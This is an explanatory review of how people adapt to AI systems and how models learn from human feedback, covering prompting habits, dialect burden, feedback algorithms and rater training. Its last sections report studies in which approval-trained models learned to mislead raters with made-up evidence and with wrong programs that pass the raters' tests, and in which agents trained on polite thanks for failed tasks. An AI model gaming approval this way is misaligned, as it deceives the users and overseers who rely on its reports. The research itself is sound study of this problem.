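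The control deployments brought back an old model, so they showed whether people's new skills helped that model, as in the left-hand column. By that measure, people would account for about 12% of the gain here instead of half. The controls in the games may therefore have missed skills that were useful only with the improved agent. A developer could look for such skills by giving the new model to newcomers as well as experienced users, or by replaying old commands on it, as Jahani and colleagues did. The comparison between the games and the replays isn't exact, because players could adjust to the old agent when it failed, while a replayed command doesn't change.

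The figure of one half is uncertain because the total gain was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the estimate for the wording was barely statistically significant. Nobody in the experiment changed models, so the results only show what people learn about a model in about 20 minutes. Long-standing users of DALL-E 2 might have kept writing short commands after an upgrade.

### The requests people stop making

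In the eleven-round experiment, commands stayed at about nine words throughout, but their content changed.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that named no card | 12.0% | 7.7% |
| Commands that named one card | 81.5% | 88.7% |
| Commands that named several cards | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Commands that mentioned an object such as a tree | 17.9% | 13.5% |
| Person's steps per set of cards | 10.0 | 8.9 |
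| Agent's steps per set of cards | 14.8 | 15.3 |

Most of these changes helped the players. They wasted fewer commands on moves that collected nothing, and they did less of the walking themselves. Avoiding commands with several cards also made sense, because a mistake with the first card could spoil the rest and take extra commands to fix.

The shift to easier commands probably explains little of the rise in accuracy. Even if the agent had failed at every command with several cards and succeeded at all the others, replacing 2.8% of commands with easier ones would have raised its accuracy by only 2.8 points. If it had failed at half of those commands and a quarter of the others, the rise would have been 0.7 points.

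The bigger harm is to the training data. At an average of about 4,200 commands per round, the agent's examples of commands with several cards fell from roughly 275 to 155. If people avoid a request because the agent is bad at it, the agent gets less practice and is likely to stay bad at it. The same would happen to the office assistant if every manager stopped asking it to merge reports.

In the game with the roles reversed, the planning software kept making hard requests. About 8% of its plans called for three cards, however badly earlier attempts had gone. People completed only 1.6% of these plans in the first round, because the machine described them so poorly. Improvement was slow until about the eighth round, but by the fourteenth people were completing 32.9%. Someone choosing their own requests would probably have given up long before then. A developer may therefore have to pay testers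 to keep trying requests that ordinary users have abandoned.

People can also hide a machine's faults by working around them. As training went on, the machine in Kojima and colleagues' game left out more of the landmarks that people needed to find a card. In samples of 100 faulty commands, the number that were too vague rose from 8 in the first round to 26 in the last, although faulty commands became much rarer overall. The researchers suggest that people may have made up for missing directions by exploring until they found the right card. A vague command would then have counted as a success in the training data, with no record of the player's extra effort.

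### Habits that outlast the model

People seem to settle quickly into a few ways of asking. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They separated each request from the phrases around it, such as "can you help me". Users kept bringing new kinds of task, but after about five conversations they had typically settled on two to four ways of asking.

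Early habits persisted. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, against 2.5% for everyone else. Some of this is personality, since polite people are polite from the start. The researchers tried to allow for that and still found a strong link, but they couldn't prove from logs like these that the early conversations caused the later habits. Users also didn't move towards a common style over time, as they might have if experience taught everyone what worked best.

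Other evidence also suggests people don't change their style much. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that people talking to ChatGPT matched its language about as much as they would match another person's, while the model matched theirs far more. *Mind the Style* (2026) found few signs that people picked up a chatbot's style in short conversations about finding a route. But these studies measured imitation, and someone can learn to give a chatbot more detail without sounding more like it.

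A new model can disrupt these habits. Zhu and colleagues found that the phrasing of 246 people became more varied after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, almost as if they were beginners again. These people had chosen to switch, so they may have been unusually keen to experiment. The change can be less welcome when users have no choice. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well.

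Companies that build software on a model face the same problem, because their programs contain commands written to suit that model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio moved its commands to a new model. The first move took a couple of months. The company then cut the time to a couple of weeks by running a fixed set of tests on the new model, rewriting the commands that failed, and repeating the tests until everything passed.

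Many developers seem to skip this work. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied how developers of open-source applications responded when AI companies withdrew the models they relied on. Only 8% of the code changes altered commands, and 11% added a line that checked the results. Many of the old commands may have worked well with the new model, but developers can't know that without testing them.

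Jahani and colleagues warn that people who adapt too closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next. Some kinds of adaptation should carry over better than others. Learning to say that she wants the figures kept will help the manager with almost any assistant, and with a human colleague. But if she has learned to type the request twice because the current version responds better that way, the next update may make the trick useless.

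### Who has to do the adapting?

Some people have to adapt much more than others. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 Americans who speak dialects that voice systems often handle badly, including African American, Caribbean and Native American varieties of English. When a system misunderstood them, 83% repeated themselves. In the three places where the survey listed these options separately, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. Half of all participants said they stopped using the technology, but since everyone surveyed used voice technology regularly, many probably meant that they gave up on that occasion or on one product.

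The survey comments suggest a heavier burden than having to repeat a command, which most people who use voice assistants have done at some point, though the survey had no comparison group. One participant used a "white voice" to get a quick answer from Apple's assistant, Siri. Another said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Several blamed themselves even though they knew the designers hadn't had people like them in mind. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes similar strain among people whose speech isn't fluent. It also cites research in which major speech recognisers made nearly twice as many errors on African American Vernacular English as on Standard American English.

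This kind of adaptation can keep a system from improving. If people change their voice for the machine, its developer collects recordings of that voice instead of their normal speech. If they give up, the developer collects nothing from them. In either case, the success rate among the remaining commands goes up, so the developer could easily conclude that the system had become better at recognizing these speakers, when they had actually stopped speaking normally to it or stopped using it.

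Written commands raise a similar problem. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests in Chinese, had a model translate each into English at several levels of skill, and gave a sample of 5,000 translations to 34 open-weight models. They rated the English on several four-point scales, such as vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on a scale went with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five, while a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of 0.21 points. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but they tended to answer a poorly organised request with poorly organised text.

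Those figures may overstate the effect of weak English alone. One of the scales measured how fully the writer had developed their ideas, and a request with little detail will get a worse answer whoever writes it. The translations also came from a model imitating learners. Zhou and colleagues tested only the first answer, which a user can often improve by asking again. They count the extra time and effort this takes as part of the inequality.

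Having software tidy up people's commands before the model sees them has worked badly in two quite different experiments. In the image study, a third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over the older model, because GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning.

In the other experiment, which used customer-service messages, Zhang and Yu (2025, *Mind the Gap*) found that people wrote more politely and grammatically to human agents than to chatbots, but gave both about the same amount of information. A model trained on messages to human agents therefore had to identify what chatbot users wanted from blunter messages. Rewriting the users' messages in the style of the training data lowered its accuracy by 1.9%. Training it on a mixture of original, terse and formal messages raised accuracy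 by 2.9%, but training it on terse messages alone lowered accuracy by 2.6%. These differences are small, but they suggest that developers should train the model on varied styles instead of rewriting users' messages.

For speech, this means recording people as they normally talk. Three quarters of the participants in Liang and Wassink's survey said they would provide voice samples to help. Developers should record such volunteers talking to someone from their own community, because they may change their voices when they talk to the machine.

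## How should a machine read feedback that depends on its own behaviour?

People judge a result partly against what they have come to expect, so the machine's past behaviour affects the feedback it gets now. The first time the office assistant keeps the sales figures in a shortened report, the manager may reply "Perfect, thank you". By the twentieth report she expects the figures and says nothing. If the assistant leaves them out again, she complains more sharply than she did at the start.

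### One step, three verdicts

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues demonstrated this with a virtual dog. Online workers had to train it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The researchers had programmed all the dog's walks in advance. On the first two walks, a "bad" dog went straight across the green, an "alright" dog took a detour around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

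| Dog's first two walks | Average rating for the first step of the third walk |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step was the same each time, but on average only people with a bad dog rewarded it. The difference between the other two groups could be chance. Improvement can't fully explain the ratings, because the "alright" dog repeated what it had done before and still got a clearly negative rating. People may have been punishing it for failing to improve.

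Trainers also change their methods as they work out how the machine learns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by sending positive or negative messages with a mouse. People could attach a message to an object, and 15 of them rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. They probably meant "use this next", since an empty bowl is not an achievement, but the algorithm treated the message as a reward for whatever Sophie had just done. Many people tried attaching messages to objects early on and stopped when doing so seemed to have no special effect.

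The researchers expected people to give feedback less often as training went on, but they gave it more often. In interviews, people said they had realised their messages were helping, even though Sophie didn't react immediately. So praise doesn't always fade, and when it does, the trainer may be tired. About 70% of the messages were positive, and most people gave mostly positive feedback even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

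Twenty years later, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) still list this as an unsolved problem in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. They point out that feedback can concern one action, a wrong guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and warn against treating these as interchangeable.

### When a small reward works as a punishment

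TAMER, an algorithm by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learns to predict how much feedback each action will get and chooses the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues found a simple way to make it unlearn a correct action. They used many quick rewards to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

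Suppose the robot's predictions were 10 for staying and 6 for moving. The robot treats a reward of 1 as evidence that staying is worth about 1, so its prediction for staying falls, and once it drops below 6 the robot moves. An approval predictor trained on users' thanks could make the same mistake. If managers praise the assistant for keeping the figures in January and take this work for granted in June, the data will make keeping the figures look less valuable. More data won't remove this error, because it is systematic.

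A machine that tries to collect as much praise as possible can also get stuck in a loop. If a trainer gives 10 points for each step towards the goal and takes away 5 for each step back, walking back and forth earns 5 points per round trip. The machine can do this forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the lesson. The trainer meant "yes, that way" and didn't intend the points to be added up. Two experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* support this reading. A model in which people comment on actions fitted their feedback better than one in which they expect the learner to maximise reward. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, later examined the same contrast.

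Side-by-side comparisons avoid much of this problem. If a rater holds two reports to the same expectation, the expectation cancels out when she says which is better. This may be why Chatbot Arena's visitors became stricter only in their absolute judgements. Expectations still affect thanks, complaints and clicks on approval buttons, because these don't compare two reports.

### Reading feedback as advantage

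MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback is close to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

advantage = value of the action − average value of the current behaviour

Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

| | Good action chosen half the time | Good action chosen 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of current behaviour | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Advantage of the good action | 0.5 | 0.1 |
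| Advantage of the bad action | −0.5 | −0.9 |

As the machine learns to choose the good action, praise for it fades and criticism of the bad one grows. By the same formula, a middling action can earn praise at first and criticism later. An action worth 0.5 has an advantage of about 0.5 when the machine nearly always chooses the bad action, and about −0.5 when it nearly always chooses the good one.

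The team's algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback to adjust the policy directly:

change in the policy = learning rate × feedback × (direction that makes the action more likely / probability of the action)

In COACH, even faint praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH divides each update by the action's probability to compensate for common actions getting more feedback just because the machine performs them more often. Because feedback changes the action probabilities directly, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* classifies COACH as guidance for the policy, whereas TAMER replaces the task's own reward with predicted feedback.

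Fading praise doesn't slow COACH down if people also criticise. Suppose training can change only the probability of the good action. When the machine chooses that action half the time, praise contributes an average push towards it of 0.5 × (0.5/0.5) = 0.5, and criticism contributes the same, for a total of 1. At 90%, praise contributes 0.9 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.1 and criticism 0.1 × (0.9/0.1) = 0.9, again totalling 1. But if the trainer only praises, the push falls from 0.5 at 50% to 0.1 at 90%. Trainers who are as positive as Sophie's may therefore slow learning down if they don't criticise mistakes.

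The total of 1 is also the rate at which the machine's real performance rises with the probability of the good action. In general, if feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH's average update points in the direction that improves performance fastest. MacGlashan and colleagues use this to show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different one might still be better.

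Trainers can't see the policy, so they have to estimate it by watching. The convergence result still holds if they measure actions against the wrong average, as long as they use the same one for every action in a given situation. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, and a trainer thinks the average is 0.7 when it is 0.5, her feedback is 0.3 and −0.7. These still differ by 1, so the push toward the better action is unchanged, and strict and lenient trainers can both teach the machine. Rewarding an empty bowl to mean "use this next" does more harm than a wrong average, because that message doesn't describe the value of the last action.

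As a result, average feedback can't measure progress. In the example it is zero at both skill levels, since at 90% the praise adds 0.9 × 0.1 and the criticism subtracts 0.1 × 0.9. A developer who plotted users' average feedback over time would see a flat line even as the machine improved.

The wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which teaching strategies COACH was designed to use. The team also reported no measurements of how well each behaviour worked.

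### A flaw in COACH and its repair

Many tasks count later rewards for less than immediate ones, multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, noticed that COACH ignores this factor. In their example, a machine can go right for a reward of 10, or left for a reward of 4 followed by another of 10 one step later. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH values left at 14 and goes left.

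Their version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ once for every step since the attempt began. They proved that it converges under three kinds of feedback:

| What the trainer reports | Original COACH | E-COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate reward for each step | Can settle on the wrong policy | Converges | Does badly, because it ignores later rewards |
| Whether the action is the one she would have chosen | Can settle on the wrong policy | Converges | Works, if it tries enough actions |
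| The advantage | Should converge | Converges | Had difficulty in a simulated test |

The repair is useful because developers rarely know in advance which kind of feedback a person will give. But the proofs assume that the trainer gives one kind consistently, and Sophie's trainers changed their approach partway through. Like COACH, E-COACH may stop at a policy that is only locally best.

### When people know they are teaching

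People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out what people want by assuming that they act as efficiently as they can. The researchers prove that acting efficiently is not always the best way to help the robot learn.

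In their example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51.

| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Two staples are the most valuable pair, but making them suggests a strong preference for staples. If the person makes one staple and one paperclip instead, she gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. She should make one of each whenever a paperclip's value is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

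The team also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid in which some areas were more valuable than others. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other areas. A teaching demonstrator visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned most when it expected people to be fairly efficient but imperfect. If it expected perfect efficiency, it couldn't distinguish between the many preferences that would have produced the same demonstration.

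A person can teach a machine even by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task in which the person's best move is sometimes to wait, because picking up an ingredient would probably mislead the robot about the meal she wants. This only works if the robot understands why she is waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best solutions assume both sides have agreed on a strategy in advance, which real users and machines haven't done.

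### What if the person isn't teaching?

A machine that expects to be taught can read too much into ordinary behaviour. In Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), a robot watches someone walk on a pavement beside some grass and has to decide whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who was just trying to get somewhere might use the pavement either way. If she used each surface half the time when both were allowed, and the robot began with even odds that the grass was allowed, seeing her on the pavement should lower that estimate to one in three. But a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so a robot that expects teaching will conclude that it is forbidden.

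The office assistant could make the same mistake with "Shorten this report". If it assumes the manager chose her words to teach it, it may reason that she would have mentioned the figures if she wanted to keep them. But she may not have thought about them.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both sides want the same outcome, each of these pairings does at least as well as the next:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects it.
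2. The person teaches and the robot takes her actions literally.
3. The person acts normally and the robot takes her actions literally.
4. The person acts normally and the robot expects teaching.

The proof has three steps. A robot that expects teaching is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so the first pairing ranks above the second. Teaching a literal robot works at least as well as acting normally in front of it, so the second ranks above the third. A literal robot is the best partner for someone acting normally, so the third ranks above the fourth. If a developer doesn't know whether people are teaching, it is safer to have the robot take them literally.

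The result with real people was stronger than the theoretical one. The data came from 60 people who had walked through a grid with three tile colours, each of which was either safe or cost them points. Some were only trying to score points. Others acted as teachers, knowing that a learner would watch them and that they would earn the learner's points too. The teachers visited several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles. A robot that took people literally worked out which tiles were safe at least as well as one that expected them to teach, even when watching the teachers.

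One reason is that people don't all teach in the way the model predicts. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people the experimenters had asked to teach. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot programmed to treat people as teachers fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the first robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in other ways that nobody identified.

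A blend of the two models predicted the teachers' moves much better, but the robot using it was no better at working out which tiles were safe. A model can gain accuracy by predicting details of people's behaviour that have little to do with what they want. This is another reason not to judge an approval predictor only by how well it matches ratings.

Teaching can still help. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) cites evidence that algorithms can learn more from people who are showing them a task than from people who are only doing it. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler machines that people find easier to teach. For the office assistant, that could mean telling users which instructions it acts on and not treating omissions as hints.

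Raters may also teach when the developer only wants their opinion. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. According to WashU, the researchers' university, players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to seek a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. A developer who used these choices to predict which offers people normally accept would get the wrong answer. The choices would be better evidence of how people think an AI should behave.

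### Training people to fit the model

A developer can also reduce the mismatch by training people to give the kind of feedback the model is designed for. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid. Most predictors for this kind of task, including the one in Christiano and colleagues (2017), are built on the assumption that people prefer the clip in which the machine collects more reward. The researchers compared this points rule with a regret rule, under which people prefer the clip whose decisions are closer to the best possible ones.

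Suppose each move costs a point, each coin earns one and the goal is worth 50. In one clip, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, for a total of 0. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins, for a total of −3. Under the points rule, the first clip is better. Under the regret rule, the second is better, because it leaves the vehicle six moves closer to the goal than the first does. That saves six points, which is more than the three coins are worth.

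The researchers taught everyone how the game was scored, then tried three ways of influencing their choices. They displayed each clip's points or regret, trained people to work out the points or regret themselves, or changed the question. The new question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for points) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret), instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule, without and then with the intervention.

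| Intervention | Points rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Without any intervention, people were closer to the regret rule, so they could be moved further towards the points rule. Displaying the number was only a test of how far people could be influenced, because a developer who could calculate the number would already know the reward. The other experiments had just nine or ten people in each group.

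In the different game, people trained on the regret rule found it harder to concentrate than those trained on the points rule, and their choices matched their rule no better than untrained people's did. But when asked how often they agreed that the path with the better number really was better, they averaged 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the points group. So training had its largest effect with the points rule, which people believed in less.

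Closer agreement usually helped the machine too, with rewards learned from the influenced choices leading to near-perfect driving more often. The clearest exception was training on the points rule in the original game. When two clips have the same number of moves, adding a fixed amount to the reward for every move changes both totals equally, so the machine can't learn that amount from the choices. It can learn it from clips that end early, but the randomly generated set had too few of the right kind. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results.

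A predictor that assumed the points rule learned well from people trained on the regret rule, even though their choices violated its assumption. The researchers suggest that it learns the advantage of each move from such choices, which is enough to drive well. So making raters fit a predictor's assumption more closely may not produce a better machine.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check the results because they knew the true score, but a shortened report has no such score. If the developer trains raters to choose whichever version keeps more figures, the raters will agree with one another more and the predictor will match them better, even if most readers want the story. She could test for this by keeping a group of untrained raters, asking them which report they prefer, and having them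 compare assistants trained on each group's verdicts.

Changing the question takes less effort than training, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to both the points the vehicle had collected and where it ended up. The question significantly shifted people towards the regret rule instead. Developers therefore need to test a new question before using it to collect thousands of ratings.

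The researchers also suggest collecting separate answers under different rules. Winning the lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket is a bad decision, and a rater who gives a winning ticket a single verdict can't express both. Similarly, a rater could say separately whether a shortened report is good and whether the assistant made a sensible choice given a vague command.

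## When does rising approval stop meaning success?

Suppose approval of the office assistant's reports rises from 70% to 90% over a year of retraining. The reports may have improved, but approval would also rise if the assistant began to make mistakes that managers can't see, if managers politely thanked it for bad reports and then rewrote them, or if the assistant persuaded managers that they had never needed the figures. In these three cases, unlike in over-optimisation, people do express more approval, but the work gets no better.

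These cases need different remedies. If the manager is just being polite, she knows the report is bad, and a careful reader may be able to tell from her reaction. Nobody can learn from her reaction about a mistake she can't see. If the assistant has changed what she wants, even a line-by-line check of the report may not settle whether the assistant did a good job.

### Who chooses the lessons?

Sirisilp Kongsilp tested politeness and hidden mistakes in *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026). Each run used a language model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to use as training examples. Overnight, the software trained a small add-on to the model on those examples, and the updated model attempted the next day's tasks.

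There were 127 of these runs, which Kongsilp calls lives. Most lasted 14 days, and some lasted a year. In nearly all of them, the model shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store, and took regular exams on 50 requests it never practised. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model's purchases matched the requests. The runs differed mainly in their judge.

| Who chose the lessons | Simulated users | Average exam score on day 14 |
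|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | Plain | 14.2 |
| The true outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | Plain | 23.1 |
| A separate reader, early version | Plain | 39.7 |
| A separate reader that asked one question | Realistic | 22.5 |
| A separate reader that asked two questions | Realistic | 45.1 |

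The models that graded their own work improved quickly and then got worse. After a week, those without user input averaged 55 and those with user input averaged 45, but by day 14 every model scored lower than it had on day 7. Kongsilp also ran five models with user input for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. A model trained on true outcomes for a year stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks. Other designs of the add-on, including some meant to protect earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline.

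Between 17% and 47% of the examples the self-judging models learned from were failed attempts. This probably explains some of the problem, but it can't explain all of it, because the share of failures was only weakly related to how well these models' runs went. The comparison with true outcomes is also slightly unfair, because with every other judge the model retried failed tasks and was trained on the resulting pairs of attempts. This extra training may have caused some of the damage.

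The models mostly learned a very simple skill, pressing "Buy Now". At the start, they bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and ran out of steps in most of the others. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, they bought something in 99% of tasks, but the average quality of a purchase fell from 67 to 63. The models that collapsed had stopped pressing the button. A subtler skill might be harder to learn or to lose.

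### Thanks for a failure

One remedy for self-judging is to have a model other than the learner read the feedback. Kongsilp trained a second small model to read the user's reaction without seeing the attempt, then froze it so nightly training couldn't change how it judged. With simulated users who said plainly whether they were satisfied, four of the five models scored between 34 and 59 after two weeks, each using seven lessons or fewer.

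A frozen reader keeps making the same mistakes. In the next experiment, the simulated users behaved more like people and often gave up politely. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" the user replied, and left. A newer version of the reader gave this reaction its top score, so the model learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Three of the five models learned from one to three attempts like this on the first night, scored between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two finished at 55 and 57.

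A few false approvals do so much damage partly because the model starts out weak. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the reader accepts, and b the share of failures that it accepts. Then

share of lessons that are successes = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the reader accepts 50% of successes and 5% of failures, and the model trains on what the reader accepts. If the model succeeds half the time, 91% of the accepted attempts are successes. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 53% are, and at 2% only 17% are. The same reader therefore gives a weaker model worse training data, and if that data weakens the model further, the next night's data will be worse again.

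Kongsilp's next remedy was to make the reader abstain when a reaction was unclear. The reader first decided whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored the result only if it was. Silence, sarcasm, moving on and thanks for the effort didn't count, and the model learned nothing from them. This two-question reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the one-question reader on the same recorded reactions.

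In new runs, four of the five models that used the two-question reader scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of models trained on true outcomes. The fifth learned from a single polite give-up on its first night and fell to zero. The other four then declined to between 36 and 44 on day 30, and to between 9 and 22 on day 60, when they did no better than models that judged themselves.

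Abstaining kept out most of the polite failures, so only 2–10% of the models' lessons were failures. But it also discarded most of the real approval. The reader accepted only 10–13% of the models' good attempts, which left them with about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or more for models trained on true outcomes. This shortage is an obvious possible cause, though models with even fewer lessons held their gains for two weeks in the earlier experiment. Training a model on just two true outcomes a day would help settle the question, but Kongsilp hasn't yet done so.

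Across 97 of the 14-day runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this figure is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures, which raises the share of failures among its lessons. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that false approvals ruin models than it first appears.

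The first night is a better test because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 models that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those finished between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other 13 finished at 28 or higher, and the one that finished lower never received a lesson.

All the users were simulated, and when the model bought nothing, the software made half of the realistic ones give up politely. The two-question reader's written guide also contained an example almost identical to the reply about the loafers, so the reader had something close to advance notice. The experiment shows how polite thanks can affect a learner, but not how often real people give them. A bigger reader may not be enough either, since a model with 32 billion parameters mistook half of the politely unhappy messages for approval, even though it had written them.

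### When the customer can't see the result

In WebShop, the simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer replied "C'est parfait" and thanked it. The two-question reader gave this reply its top score with 99% confidence, and it was right that the customer was satisfied.

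Only 20% of the conversations that the reader accepted were successes, and the rest were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on the exams fell from 23% to 4%.

For airline tasks, thanks were a misleading sign of success. Before any training, the reader accepted 30% of the failed conversations and only 6% of the successful ones. By the formula above, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would get about 6% of its lessons from successes. One likely reason is that some airline requests should be refused, and few customers warmly thank an agent for a refusal.

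The larger model's score on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% when it learned from reactions, but rose from 28% to 35% when it trained instead on true outcomes, checked in the database. Even with true outcomes, though, its overall score fell from 23% to 13%. Nearly three quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often, and it got much worse at telephone support, which it never practised. The details are uncertain because these figures come from small tests and three runs per condition, with no untrained model for comparison.

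Most products have no database that records whether a report served its reader. Kongsilp therefore suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. People are less likely to do these things out of courtesy, and a hidden mistake may have come to light by then. But this evidence arrives late, and it still leaves out people who put up with a bad result, like the Alexa customers who got the wrong song and let it play.

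### Do models learn to convince raters?

Another remedy is to ask people who can see the result. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well real people judge the work of a model trained for approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer, with access to the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

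The team used two different approval predictors for the question task, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgements of similar answers. In all three set-ups, approval rose after training but correctness barely improved.

| | Questions, general predictor | Questions, task-specific predictor | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
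| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests raters wrote. In a pilot, raters had relied on a few simple tests, so the team had trained the model to pass the two simplest ones. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

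People have often cited this study as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems in its code. During training, the software cut passages to about a tenth of their average length, so in roughly 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The predictor never saw the passage. With no way to learn which answers were right, the model could earn a higher score only by arguing better. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, their model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

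They then gave the full passage to both the model and the predictor, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between predicted approval and correctness disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so what the model learned depended mostly on access to the passage. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper hadn't mentioned this design choice.

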